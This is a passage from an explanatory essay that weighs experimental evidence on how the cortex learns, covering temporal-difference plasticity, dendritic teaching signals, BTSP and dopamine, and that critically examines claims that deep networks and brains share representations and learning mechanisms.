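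### O'Reilly's claim that only one theory is sufficient

O'Reilly thinks the evidence is already strong enough to choose one theory. He applies Marr's three levels as a series of tests. A theory must approximate an algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, run on known circuits of the cortex and thalamus, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. He argues that only backpropagation passes the first, computational test, and that his temporal theory is the only way of approximating it that passes the other two. He calls this conclusion deliberately provocative.

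O'Reilly's argument is weakest where it moves from backpropagation to his own theory. Large language models show that learning with exact gradients scales. His software, Axon, has trained networks of spiking neurons on a range of demanding cognitive tasks, but not at that scale. If the success of backpropagation counts as evidence for an approximation of it, then it also counts as evidence for predictive coding, the dendritic model, and any other rule that stays close to the gradient.

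O'Reilly argues that the cortex is too densely interconnected to keep predictions, outcomes and errors in separate channels, as predictive coding requires. He adds that in the standard version only errors pass upwards beyond the first layer, whereas higher areas clearly represent what is there. Whittington and Bogacz point out that activity in the visual cortex increases when what an animal sees doesn't match its own movement, which favours explicit error signals. But they accept that nobody has unequivocal evidence for separate populations of error neurons. O'Reilly's objection is strongest against models with such populations and weaker against dendritic models, which keep the signals apart inside a single cell.

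Whittington and Bogacz also doubt that only one of the models has to be right, since they may describe different circuits in a brain far more complicated than any of them. They think temporal errors suit predicting the next sensory input, while explicit errors suit tasks where the answer comes at an unpredictable time. A network could also combine predictive coding, which learns faster in their comparison, with dendritic errors, which allow quicker responses after training.

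O'Reilly's account includes more than one mechanism. He describes a fast form of plasticity in the output neurons of the cortex and hippocampus, driven by signals to their far dendrites and using eligibility traces that last for seconds. He regards it as a complement to the slow learning between layers, so his claim of sufficiency covers only the slow learning. He also says that more experiments are essential to decide between the remaining possibilities. Unlike Hebbian accounts, his theory predicts that the synapse between two connected neurons should not get stronger if both fire fast and steadily.

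## What experiments show about how the cortex learns

Nobody can yet watch every synapse in a cortex while an animal learns, so each experiment tests one part of a theory. O'Reilly's prediction about steady firing is relatively easy to test because it concerns a single synapse, and researchers can control the activity on both sides of it.

### Rising and falling activity

*Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang, Flores and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction in slices of mouse brain. It is a preprint, and O'Reilly is one of its authors. The researchers stimulated the fibres leading into CA1, the output area of the hippocampus, at 25 or 50 pulses per second (Hz) while injecting a weaker or stronger current into one of the receiving cells.

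Each pattern lasted 200 milliseconds, the length of one cycle in O'Reilly's theory. The first half stood for the prediction and the second for the outcome. After ten repetitions, the researchers spent at least half an hour tracking the cell's response to a standard test pulse.

O'Reilly's learning rule is Δ*w* = *x*⁺*y*⁺ − *x*⁻*y*⁻, where *x* and *y* are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons during the outcome (+) and the prediction (−). If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2, a rise from low to high in both neurons gives 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. Hebb's rule adds the two products, which gives 5. The table compares both rules with the response measured after 30 to 35 minutes, where 1 means no change.

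| Input in the two halves | Temporal rule | Hebb's rule | Response (± standard error) | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Hz, then 50 Hz | 3 | 5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 Hz, then 25 Hz | −3 | 5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 25 Hz throughout | 0 | 2 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 Hz throughout | 0 | 8 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The clearest result is that rising and falling activity had opposite effects, with one strengthening the synapses and the other weakening them, even though both patterns contain the same total activity. No rule based on total activity alone can explain the difference of 0.69, which is nearly four times its standard error.

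The evidence on steady activity is weaker. If a synapse responded only to the level of activity in the second half, steady fast input would strengthen it as much as a rise would. The measured difference between those two conditions is 0.33, just under twice its standard error, so a larger sample could still show that steady fast input strengthens synapses a little.

In the experiment, the receiving cells often fired less than the researchers intended, so the researchers held the injected currents fixed and let the firing rates vary. O'Reilly's summary instead describes both neurons as firing at 25 or 50 Hz, and it misprints the steady fast condition as 50 Hz followed by 5 Hz.

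A slice also has no task to learn. The experimenters supplied both the "prediction" and the "outcome", so we can't tell from this whether a living cortex produces the two in that order, or whether a change in a neuron's activity reflects its share of an error. The cells came from the hippocampus of mice 16 to 18 days old, whereas O'Reilly's theory is mainly about the neocortex. Jang and colleagues, who call the results a first step, didn't test the two enzymes that are supposed to detect the change.

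### Teaching signals for individual neurons

To recognise an error signal in a living animal, a researcher needs to know what the right signal would be. Usually nobody knows whether a particular neuron should fire more or less for the animal to do better. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), working in Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, solved this in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by assigning each neuron its role in the task. *Nature* published the paper in February 2026, but the numbers below are from the January 2025 preprint.

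The team picked eight or ten pyramidal neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex and split them at random into two groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse got sugar water if the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds. The researchers set the threshold for a reward so that the neurons' activity before training would have earned one about half the time. Six mice succeeded an average of 63% of the time over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. They improved mostly by quietening the neurons that turned the pattern away.

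Francioni and colleagues used a microscope to record calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, near the cell body and far up the apical dendrite. The two places usually respond together, so the researchers fitted a line that predicts the size of the dendrite's response from the response near the cell body. They then measured how far each dendritic response lay above or below the line. This difference is the part of the dendrite's activity that the response near the cell body doesn't predict.

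As the pattern approached the target, this difference moved in opposite directions in the two groups, whereas it would have moved the same way in both if every neuron received the same broadcast signal. While the error was shrinking, the difference averaged 0.005 standard deviations in the neurons that helped and −0.14 in those that hindered. While the error was growing, the averages were −0.10 and 0.05. These effects are small, but they appeared in all six mice and remained among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods.

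The dendritic signals also contained some information about success. A classifier using only these signals could tell upcoming success from failure 57% of the time, and rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In a second group of mice, the team used light to activate inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex, which act on the apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice did not learn the task. Their accuracy in the later days was 56%, not reliably above chance. This is evidence that the signals matter, but the light also cut the rate of activity near the cell bodies by about 80%. The team recalibrated the task to the lower activity, but a mostly silent cortex might learn badly for other reasons.

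The signals followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas backpropagation sends the error itself. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from. They could come from higher areas of the cortex, chemicals such as dopamine, or local circuits. The signals may also partly serve ongoing computation instead of changing synapses.

The experiment is also a limited test of how deep networks learn, because the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly. They correspond to the output layer, where credit assignment is easy. The hard case is a neuron that affects the result only through other neurons. Neurons outside the two groups did show the same opposite signals if their activity was correlated with either group. This could mean that credit reaches them too, but shared inputs could produce the same pattern.

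### Gradients and human brain activity

Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), from Meta AI and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, looked for error signals in the human brain in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*. They reasoned that if a brain passes errors back from level to level, some of its activity should resemble the gradients in an artificial network.

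The data came from two existing sets of recordings. In one, eight people each looked at 10,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in fine spatial detail but slowly. In the other, four people looked at 22,500 photographs during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons with much better timing but less precise location.

The researchers gave the photographs to DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images. In DINOv3, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the student's. For each photograph, the researchers collected the activations of 12 layers and the gradients that backpropagation sends back through them. They compressed each set to 300 numbers, fitted a linear equation that predicts brain activity from those numbers, and tested it on held-back photographs.

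Gradients predicted brain activity, and combining them with activations gave better predictions than activations alone, even though the researchers kept the total at 300 numbers. The gain was largest in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after a photograph appeared. The researchers found similar results with seven other vision models.

However, the gradients did not match the brain in the order backpropagation predicts. As in earlier studies, activations from early layers matched areas near the primary visual cortex, and those from later layers matched areas further away (*r* = 0.35). Gradients should follow the same order if each level of the brain holds the error for the corresponding layer, but their correlation was −0.27. This correlation is weak (*p* = 0.04), and distance accounts for only about 7% of the variation in which layer's gradients fit best. The result is better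 evidence that the expected order is missing than that the brain reverses it.

The timing also didn't fit a backward pass. Early layers' activations matched the MEG signal sooner than later layers' did. The gradients should then have matched in the reverse order, from the last layer to the first. Instead, the gradients of all layers matched best at the same moment, which was also when the last layer's activations did.

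The positive result has a simpler explanation than that brains compute gradients. A gradient is a complicated function of the photograph, so it may describe features that a linear equation can't extract from the activations. The brain may respond to those features without computing any error.

The negative result is limited too. The gradients depend on DINOv3's own loss and weights, and a brain that followed the gradient of another loss could produce different errors. Raugel and colleagues point out that DINOv3 processes only still images, has no recurrent loops and learns from batches. They add that neither kind of recording can separate the layers of the cortex or show what happens at a synapse. Because they reduced the MEG signal to 30 samples per second, a backward pass that moved between levels in less than about 33 milliseconds could look simultaneous.

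The recordings also have little to do with learning. The MEG participants only had to keep their eyes fixed. The fMRI participants did a recognition task, but nobody measured whether their vision improved, and a visual system that has little left to learn may have little error to send back. Training DINOv3 from scratch gave some reason to worry about this, because the extra contribution of its gradients peaked after 10,000 steps and then declined as the student caught up with the teacher. The map of gradients across the brain came from the model after 500,000 steps. A fairer test would compare the model and the person while both are learning.

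### Learning from a single event

Synapses in CA1 can also change much faster than they did in the experiment by Jang and colleagues. Many CA1 neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. Hebbian learning doesn't easily explain how a place field could form quickly. It requires neurons to fire together many times, each time within a very short interval, as The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper* explains.

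Bittner, Magee and colleagues found another mechanism, now called *behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity* (BTSP). They recorded from inside CA1 neurons while head-fixed mice moved through an environment. A new place field depended on a plateau potential, a long-lasting rise in voltage in the cell's dendrites. According to *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model*, the experimenters could also trigger a plateau by injecting current into the cell body. They inferred that synapses active within several seconds of the plateau had changed, and later work that activated those inputs with light confirmed this inference.

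A plateau potential changes a synapse only in combination with input to that synapse. *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* reports that the synapse strengthens if its input arrives during the plateau or several hundred milliseconds before it, even if the input was too weak to make the cell fire. Researchers have reproduced the effect in slices.

It also happens during ordinary learning. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, Grienberger and Magee followed mice running laps. After an average of 22.6 laps, silent neurons acquired place fields in a single lap. These neurons had been active at the location of the future field on an average of only 1.2 earlier laps, so there was little opportunity for gradual strengthening through repeated firing.

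The long time window explains why the width of a new field depends on how fast the mouse was running when the field formed. If the window were two seconds long, a mouse running at 10 centimetres per second would cover 20 centimetres in that time, and one running at 30 centimetres per second would cover 60. The field also begins before the spot where the plateau occurred, so on later laps the cell fires as the mouse approaches that spot.

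BTSP can also weaken synapses. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, a 2021 study, found that a plateau near an existing place field produced less strengthening and more weakening. By changing the cell's voltage and modelling the results, the researchers concluded that this effect depended on how strong each synapse already was, and not on the cell's own activity, which had first seemed to be the cause. Plateaus strengthened weak inputs and weakened strong ones.

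These findings are some of the best evidence for eligibility traces. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (Cone and Shouval, 2021) reproduces them in a model with two traces at each synapse, one for strengthening and one for weakening. The traces last for seconds, and a plateau converts them into a lasting change. Theories of error-driven learning need something similar. The simulated networks in *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) learned robustly only if the timescale of plasticity was 10 to 100 times the length of a stimulus, which is 0.3 to 3 seconds for a 30-millisecond stimulus.

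It is less clear what the plateau represents. In CA1, input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex triggers it. Jang and colleagues note that this input can encode cues that predict reward, which would explain why CA1 has more place fields around rewarded locations. The plateau therefore works as a teaching signal for one cell at a time, but nobody has shown that it reflects an error or that the resulting changes reduce one. In *Credit Assignment via Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, Cone, Clopath and Costa apply a generalised version of the rule to supervised learning tasks, so the rule could in principle be part of a system that learns from targets.

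Most of this evidence comes from the hippocampus. Researchers have recently described a similar mechanism in the pyramidal neurons of layer 5 of the neocortex, the layer that Francioni and colleagues recorded from. O'Reilly says the source of the teaching signal there is still unclear, and that the changes in CA1 are generally temporary.

### Dopamine and broadcast signals

The dendritic signals and plateau potentials can differ from cell to cell. Dopamine is the usual example of a teaching signal that doesn't. The standard account compares the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain with the error in *temporal-difference learning*, a method by which a program learns to predict reward. In its simplest form, the error is

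δ = *r* + *V*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is the reward just received and *V* is the reward the learner expects from that point on. Suppose a light always precedes one drop of juice. Before learning, *V* is 0 throughout, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, *V* jumps to 1 when the light comes on, which produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice then produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the learner expected it. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

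This kind of error is easy to confuse with the one in O'Reilly's theory because both involve a change over time. Jang and colleagues stress that dopamine neurons represent the error explicitly in their firing rates, whereas in O'Reilly's theory it exists only as a change in the activity of ordinary neurons throughout the cortex. Some neuroscientists dispute the prediction-error account of dopamine, and none of the experiments above tests it.

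Even if the account is right, dopamine would be as inefficient as any other broadcast signal, as Harnett points out in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*. Dopamine may help with a different problem, which is that rewards can arrive late. O'Reilly cites evidence that dopamine and similar chemicals act on eligibility traces. The evidence comes from the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and more recently from the neocortex.

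### Consequences for the learning rules

Hebb's rule is the least adequate as a complete account of how the cortex learns. It can't explain why the same total activity strengthens a synapse in one order and weakens it in another or, in its usual form, why synapses change when their activity ended seconds earlier. It may still operate alongside other rules, because well-established evidence shows that the amount of calcium entering a cell affects whether its synapses strengthen or weaken.

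If the results of Francioni and colleagues hold up, reward-modulated perturbation is also insufficient, because a single broadcast signal can't by itself produce opposite signals in neighbouring neurons. Roelfsema's proposal is still consistent with these results, since it combines a global dopamine signal with feedback to the neurons responsible.

The same results favour the dendritic models of Sacramento and Payeur, which predicted that feedback to the apical dendrites would differ from neuron to neuron. But Francioni and colleagues say that target propagation could also fit the results, and the dendritic models would need some revision to explain why the signals follow the change in the error.

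Jang and colleagues' results support GeneRec and equilibrium propagation, which both need a synapse that responds to a change between two phases. Francioni and colleagues regard separate phases as biologically implausible and see the dendrites as a way to avoid them. But the two groups studied different cells on different timescales, and a brain could use both methods.

The findings of Raugel and colleagues are mainly evidence against a backward pass in which the error for each level appears as activity at that level, one level after another. They are weaker evidence against predictive coding, in which errors at every level settle together and which Raugel and colleagues list among the remaining candidates. They hardly affect O'Reilly's theory, because its error is the difference between two successive states, and an equation fitted separately at each moment wouldn't isolate that difference.

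BTSP is evidence for eligibility traces and cell-specific teaching signals, but it fits poorly with the idea that all learning is gradient descent. Gradient descent makes many small changes, and it is guaranteed to improve performance only when they are small, whereas a place field that appears in one lap is a large change. This would fit the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly, although the layer 5 findings suggest that the neocortex may also have a fast mechanism.

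None of these experiments traces an error back through two levels of neurons, as backpropagation was invented to do. Harnett's method could be extended to test this. Researchers would connect one set of neurons to the screen and record the dendrites of neurons that influence the screen only through that set. They would then swap the roles of the two groups. In the two-weight chain, reversing the sign of the second weight reversed the gradient for the first, so if the brain uses any rule that approximates the gradient, the upstream signals should reverse as well.

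## Whether trained networks and brains form the same internal representations

Researchers can compare a brain's responses to pictures or sentences with a trained network's activations without knowing how the brain learned. They have found a resemblance in many of these comparisons, but they agree much less about what it means.

### How an encoding model works

The usual tool is an *encoding model*, which predicts brain recordings from a network's activations. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, used a typical version:

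1. Show the same photographs to a person and a network.
2. Put the network's activations in a table *X*, with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit. Put the recordings in a table *Y*, with a row for each photograph and a column for each recorded location.
3. Using four-fifths of the photographs, find the weights *W* that minimise ‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².
4. Use *W* to predict the recordings for the remaining photographs, and correlate the predictions with the real recordings.
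5. Repeat until each fifth has been the test set once, then average the correlations.

The first term in step 3 is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a regression on thousands of units could fit the noise in the training recordings and then predict poorly on new photographs. Researchers call the average correlation an encoding score or brain score.

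A weighted sum of units is enough to predict a neuron's response, so no single unit has to behave like the neuron. Researchers use only weighted sums because a more flexible function could do the visual processing itself, starting from the raw pixels. A high score therefore means the network contains information about the neuron's response in an easily readable form.

### What "100% of explainable variance" means

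Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and recording equipment adds noise. No model can predict this variation from the picture. Researchers therefore estimate the highest score any model could get, called the *noise ceiling*, and divide each model's score by it. They can estimate the ceiling from responses to the same picture shown repeatedly, or from how well some people's recordings predict another person's.

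Suppose the picture accounts for a quarter of the variance in a recording and noise accounts for the rest. A perfect model's predictions would correlate with the recording at √0.25 = 0.5. A model that reaches 0.4 is at 0.4/0.5, or 80%, of that ceiling. It explains 0.4² = 0.16, or 16%, of the total variance, which is 0.16/0.25, or 64%, of the explainable variance.

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known claim of a perfect score. It compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening to stories. GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, did best overall, scoring close to 100% of the ceiling on two datasets and 32% on the third.

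The ceilings were correlations of only 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. Even a model with a perfect score would explain about 10% of the variance in the recordings in the first dataset and about 3% in the second. For comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues cite a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys.

Some of the remaining variance is meaningful. A reader's wandering thoughts are brain activity, but this calculation counts them as noise. A ceiling based on agreement between people also excludes reliable responses that are specific to one person. fMRI, which supplied two of the three datasets, blurs together the activity of very many neurons. A score of 100% therefore means that a model predicts everything the researchers could expect to predict from those stimuli, with that instrument, in the regions they chose.

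### Evidence that networks resemble brains

Much of the later work builds on *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), by Yamins, Hong and colleagues. They recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques looking at 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They then tested nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image.

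Networks that classified the objects better also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among randomly chosen networks and 0.78 among those found by a search for good classifiers. The team then built a four-layer network for classification, using neural data only to fit the final linear map. It explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best comparison models. Its third layer was the best match for V4, the area that provides most of IT's input. A hypothetical model given only each object's category predicted IT less well, so the network and IT share more than the ability to tell categories apart.

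Schrimpf and colleagues found a similar pattern in language. Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (*r* = 0.44), but performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, was not related to brain scores. They took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction. Untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, still averaged about 51% of the ceiling, which suggested the transformer architecture itself was somewhat brain-like.

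Models in these comparisons usually differ in many ways. Raugel and colleagues avoided this problem by training several versions of DINOv3, the vision model from their later study of gradients, and varying its size, training or images. They used the same two sets of fMRI and MEG recordings. Their scores are plain correlations averaged across the brain, without a noise ceiling, so they look low compared with Schrimpf's.

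Training the largest version raised its average fMRI score from 0.03 to 0.09, with a peak of 0.45 at the best location. It reached half its final score after about 2% of its training. Versions trained on 10 million satellite images or microscope images of cells became more brain-like, but a version trained on the same number of everyday photographs became even more so.

### Larger and better models

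Raugel and colleagues also trained four sizes of DINOv3 on the same photographs for the same number of steps.

| Version | Parameters | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Making the network about 50 times larger raised the score by 11%, mostly by improving predictions in higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. The largest version, with 7 billion parameters and a longer training run, averaged only 0.09, though that average may cover different brain locations. Bigger networks also give the regression more activations, which could explain some of the gain.

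Better language models are not necessarily more brain-like, at least as measured by brain scores. In 2023, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth reported in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* that these scores rose with the logarithm of model size, up to 30 billion parameters. But AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, found that size did not reliably predict the scores after they controlled for the number of features. They also found that the relationship between next-word prediction and brain scores faded once models surpassed human proficiency at language.

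### Confounds in language-model scores

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three datasets behind Schrimpf's result. They first examined how earlier studies had split the data into training and test sets. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so recordings from neighbouring sentences in a passage resemble each other. If sentences are assigned to the two sets at random, a model can do well on a test sentence because it was trained on recordings from neighbouring sentences.

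To measure this effect, the team built features with no linguistic content, which encoded only which passage a sentence came from and which other sentences were near it. With random splits, these features predicted the main fMRI dataset better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 63% in the other.

When Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage entirely in either the training or the test set, GPT2-XL explained only 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in the two experiments. A much simpler model explained 2.5% and 4.0%. It used each sentence's length and position in the passage, and a list of numbers for each word that didn't depend on context. On the story-listening dataset, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

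The reanalysis also undermines the argument from untrained networks. Sentence length and position accounted for 98% to 100% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained on the main dataset. The network's activations reflect both even without training. One of its fixed functions makes activations positive on average, so summing them over a longer sentence gives a larger total. The network also receives a marker for each word's position.

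In the third dataset, from electrodes on the surface of the brain, the position of a word in its sentence accounted for 82% of what trained GPT2-XL explained. That signal may come from the brain building up the meaning of the sentence, so position may not be a nuisance in a study of how people understand language. But a simple counter predicts the signal almost as well as GPT2-XL does, so the signal is poor evidence that the brain works like GPT2-XL.

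A larger follow-up by Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025), *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, found similar problems across more models and datasets. The reviewer in *Open reviews* (2025) agreed that random splits are a mistake, but attributed the affected results to "a particular thread of papers". Hadidi and colleagues also say that many studies avoid these pitfalls. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that correlations between models and brains persist with fewer features and with other measures of similarity. Feghhi and colleagues didn't test datasets with many hours of recordings per person, where complex features might have a larger advantage.

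The broadest negative result is less convincing. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required models to pass four tests at once, and none of 146 combined comparisons did. But only 35 of 414 prediction scores were positive even before the controls, so the models were already predicting these recordings badly. In one dataset, a real brain substituted for the model also failed the test of matching the pattern across brain locations, so we can learn little from a model's failure there.

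Language models and brains probably still resemble each other after better controls, though the resemblance may mostly reflect word meanings. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the layers that predicted it best didn't follow the pattern expected from how surprising each word was or how much the layers compressed information. This counts against Schrimpf's explanation that the match comes from a shared goal of prediction.

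### Tests that separate networks from people

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue more broadly in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that deep networks fail to explain many results from controlled psychology experiments. These experiments separate features that vary together in ordinary photographs. Chairs and faces, for example, differ in both shape and texture, so a network that represents texture could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape.

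A well-known example is an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but standard networks of the late 2010s usually called it an elephant. Google's much larger ViT-22B, from 2023, relied on shape far more often, though still less than people do. Bowers and colleagues also discuss how people group separate marks into a whole and how sensitive people are to the arrangement of an object's parts.

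Tal Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain, so one network's failure is a reason to build a better one. This is a good defence of the research programme, but it also makes one network's success weak support for the general claim that brains are deep networks, because some network could fit almost any finding.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) looked for stimuli that a network cannot tell apart. They started with noise and adjusted it until it produced the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. The network then classified the two alike. When the researchers matched a late layer, people usually couldn't recognise the result. Other networks often couldn't either, so much of what each network was insensitive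 to was specific to that network.

How recognisable these stimuli were also had little to do with how well a network matched the brain on standard comparisons. An encoding score measures whether a network keeps the information needed to predict a neuron's responses, whereas this test shows what information the network discards. A network can therefore predict neurons well while discarding different information from the brain. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image made the stimuli more recognisable, so the mismatch isn't equally severe in every deep network.

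A third criticism concerns *grid cells*, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Several teams had reported that networks trained to track their own position developed similar units. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained many such networks with different settings. Most learned the task, but grid-like units appeared only with particular settings, especially for how the training targets encoded position.

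Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their earlier theory had predicted which choices would produce grid cells and which would not. Both sides can be right about the simulations. If the theory is correct, grid cells result from the task combined with a specific code for position. Learning the task by gradient descent is not enough to produce them, and the modeller has to justify the rest of the set-up on biological grounds.

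### From similar representations to a similar algorithm

*Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?* notes that some researchers take these findings as evidence that networks converge on the brain's algorithms as well as its representations. If those algorithms include the learning algorithm, the encoding method is badly suited to showing that convergence.

The two-weight chain is an extreme case. After one training step, its first weight was 0.7 with backpropagation, 0.6 with feedback alignment and 0.55 with Hebb's rule. The hidden activation is this weight times the input, so the three networks' activations differ only by a constant factor across any set of inputs. A linear regression without a penalty corrects for that factor, so all three networks and the untrained chain would get exactly the same encoding score for every neuron.

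The DINOv3 results show that training changes a large network's score, but other procedures can raise it too. Yamins and colleagues first tested networks with random filter weights, and found the good ones by searching over settings such as the number of layers and the range of the weights. The better these networks were at classification, the better they predicted IT. This supports the idea that selection for a task produces brain-like features, but the selection can happen without gradient descent, and evolution could do some of it.

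Another explanation is that networks and brains receive similar input. Edges, textures and objects recur both in a network's training photographs and in what people see, so any competent learner might learn to represent them. This would explain why training on everyday photographs made DINOv3 more brain-like than training on satellite images did. It would also explain why satellite images helped at all, since they share some simple visual features with everyday scenes.

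Even choosing between known networks by their fit is unreliable. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, researchers generated artificial human judgements from one of 20 vision models, then fitted all 20 to those judgements. The best-fitting model wasn't always the one that had generated them. If a linear fit can pick the wrong network when the answer is known, it can hardly identify a brain's learning rule. *Only Brains Align with Brains* adds that rankings of vision models depend on how similarity is measured, and proposes that models should also reproduce the pattern of similarities between brain regions.

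The order in which representations develop is more relevant to learning. In the work of Raugel and colleagues, DINOv3 came to match early visual areas first and prefrontal areas last. Areas it matched later tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood (*r* = 0.88) and to have less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals (*r* = −0.85). The timing also followed distance from the primary visual cortex (*r* = 0.91), so these correlations are not independent confirmations. The brain recordings came only from adults. Any system that builds complex features from simple ones would probably acquire the simple ones first, whatever learning rule it used.

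In their later study, Raugel and colleagues concluded that deep networks and brains may share representational content but learn it in fundamentally different ways. The similarity is better evidence that the brain is a deep learning system in the *class of models* sense than in the *way of learning* sense. It shows that deep networks can hold much of the information that visual cortex holds, arranged across layers in roughly the same order. The evidence is strongest for vision and considerably weaker for language, where simple properties of words and sentences explain much of the match.

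## What the brain has built in and how little data it needs

In the deep learning *recipe*, a fairly simple architecture learns nearly everything from data. The human brain fits this recipe only if evolution builds little into it, so it matters how much structure the genome supplies and how much experience a child needs.

### One general learner

Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that people learn all their significant mental algorithms, and that evolution supplies only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture, and a small library of simple circuits. Cannell contrasts this with the evolved modularity hypothesis of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, in which the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolved for tasks such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. He says the two views differ mainly in how much task-specific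 information they attribute to the genome and how much to experience.

Cannell's case starts with the neocortex, which has much the same layered structure in the areas that handle vision, hearing and movement. If every ability needed its own kind of circuit, we would expect more variety. But the same areas appear in the same places in nearly every brain, and he admits that this seems to favour modularity. A uniform cortex could still produce this pattern, because the nerves from the eyes and ears always lead to the same places.

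One way to test this is to change where the nerves lead. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to what would normally have become auditory cortex. That cortex developed the edge-detecting responses typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than with normal visual cortex. Cannell also cites brain scans of blind people who navigate by listening to echoes. They process the echoes mostly in what would otherwise be visual cortex.

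These results show that a patch of cortex can perform a function it did not evolve to perform. They are weaker evidence that little is built in, since the rewired patch kept its layers, cell types and learning rules, and its input came from a retina wired largely by the genome. They also leave open whether the cortex learns by gradient descent.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, explain how a general learner could succeed without discovering any rules. They think brains and artificial networks both work by "direct fit", adjusting an enormous number of parameters until their behaviour suits the world. A cubic millimetre of cortex has about 50,000 neurons, each with about 6,000 adjustable synapses, which makes about 300 million parameters.

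They illustrate the idea with a network with three hidden layers, trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points accurately within that range but poorly outside it, so it had not learned the rule for a sine wave. They then trained it on a curve that followed the sine wave in the middle and varied arbitrarily on both sides, out to −15 and 15. The network fitted the whole curve, which the formula for a sine wave could not do. A learner whose experience covers a wide enough range rarely has to make predictions outside it.

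Direct fit therefore needs a lot of data. Hasson and colleagues argue that children get enough, because they may see thousands of examples of many everyday categories each year, from thousands of viewpoints. But one of their main examples, a face-recognition network called FaceNet, learned from 200 million images of 8 million people, while a person knows roughly 5,000 faces. Hasson and colleagues predict that the same network would perform more like a person if it were trained on a few million images of 5,000 people. That seems plausible for faces, but the gap between children and machines is harder to explain for language.

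### Innate behaviour and early concepts

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice fostered by another species still dig like their biological parents.

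Zador gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult ability at birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it can reproduce sooner. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better final performance, or when the environment changes too quickly for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

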